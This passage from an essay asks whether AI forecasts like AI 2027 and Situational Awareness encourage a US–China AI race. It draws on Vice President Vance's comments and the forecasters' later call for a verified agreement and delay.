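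The slowdown ending gives less reason to hold back, because the United States pauses only briefly and still ends up largely in control of the world. A reader who finds that ending believable could conclude that America should race, but with slightly better safety research.

Vice President Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The scenario had reached someone powerful without removing his worry about China, but it may not have caused that worry, since American politicians had talked about an AI race with China for years.

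The objection therefore holds in part, though nobody has measured the size of the risk. It is stronger against *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner predicts a race and also argues that America must win it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project instead recommended a verified agreement with China and a long delay. The 1968 reviewer thought that forecasters lose some credibility when they also campaign. This is a real drawback, since readers may now wonder whether the team's policy influences its predicted dates. But if a published forecast can push governments towards a race, forecasters have good reason to say publicly how to avoid one.
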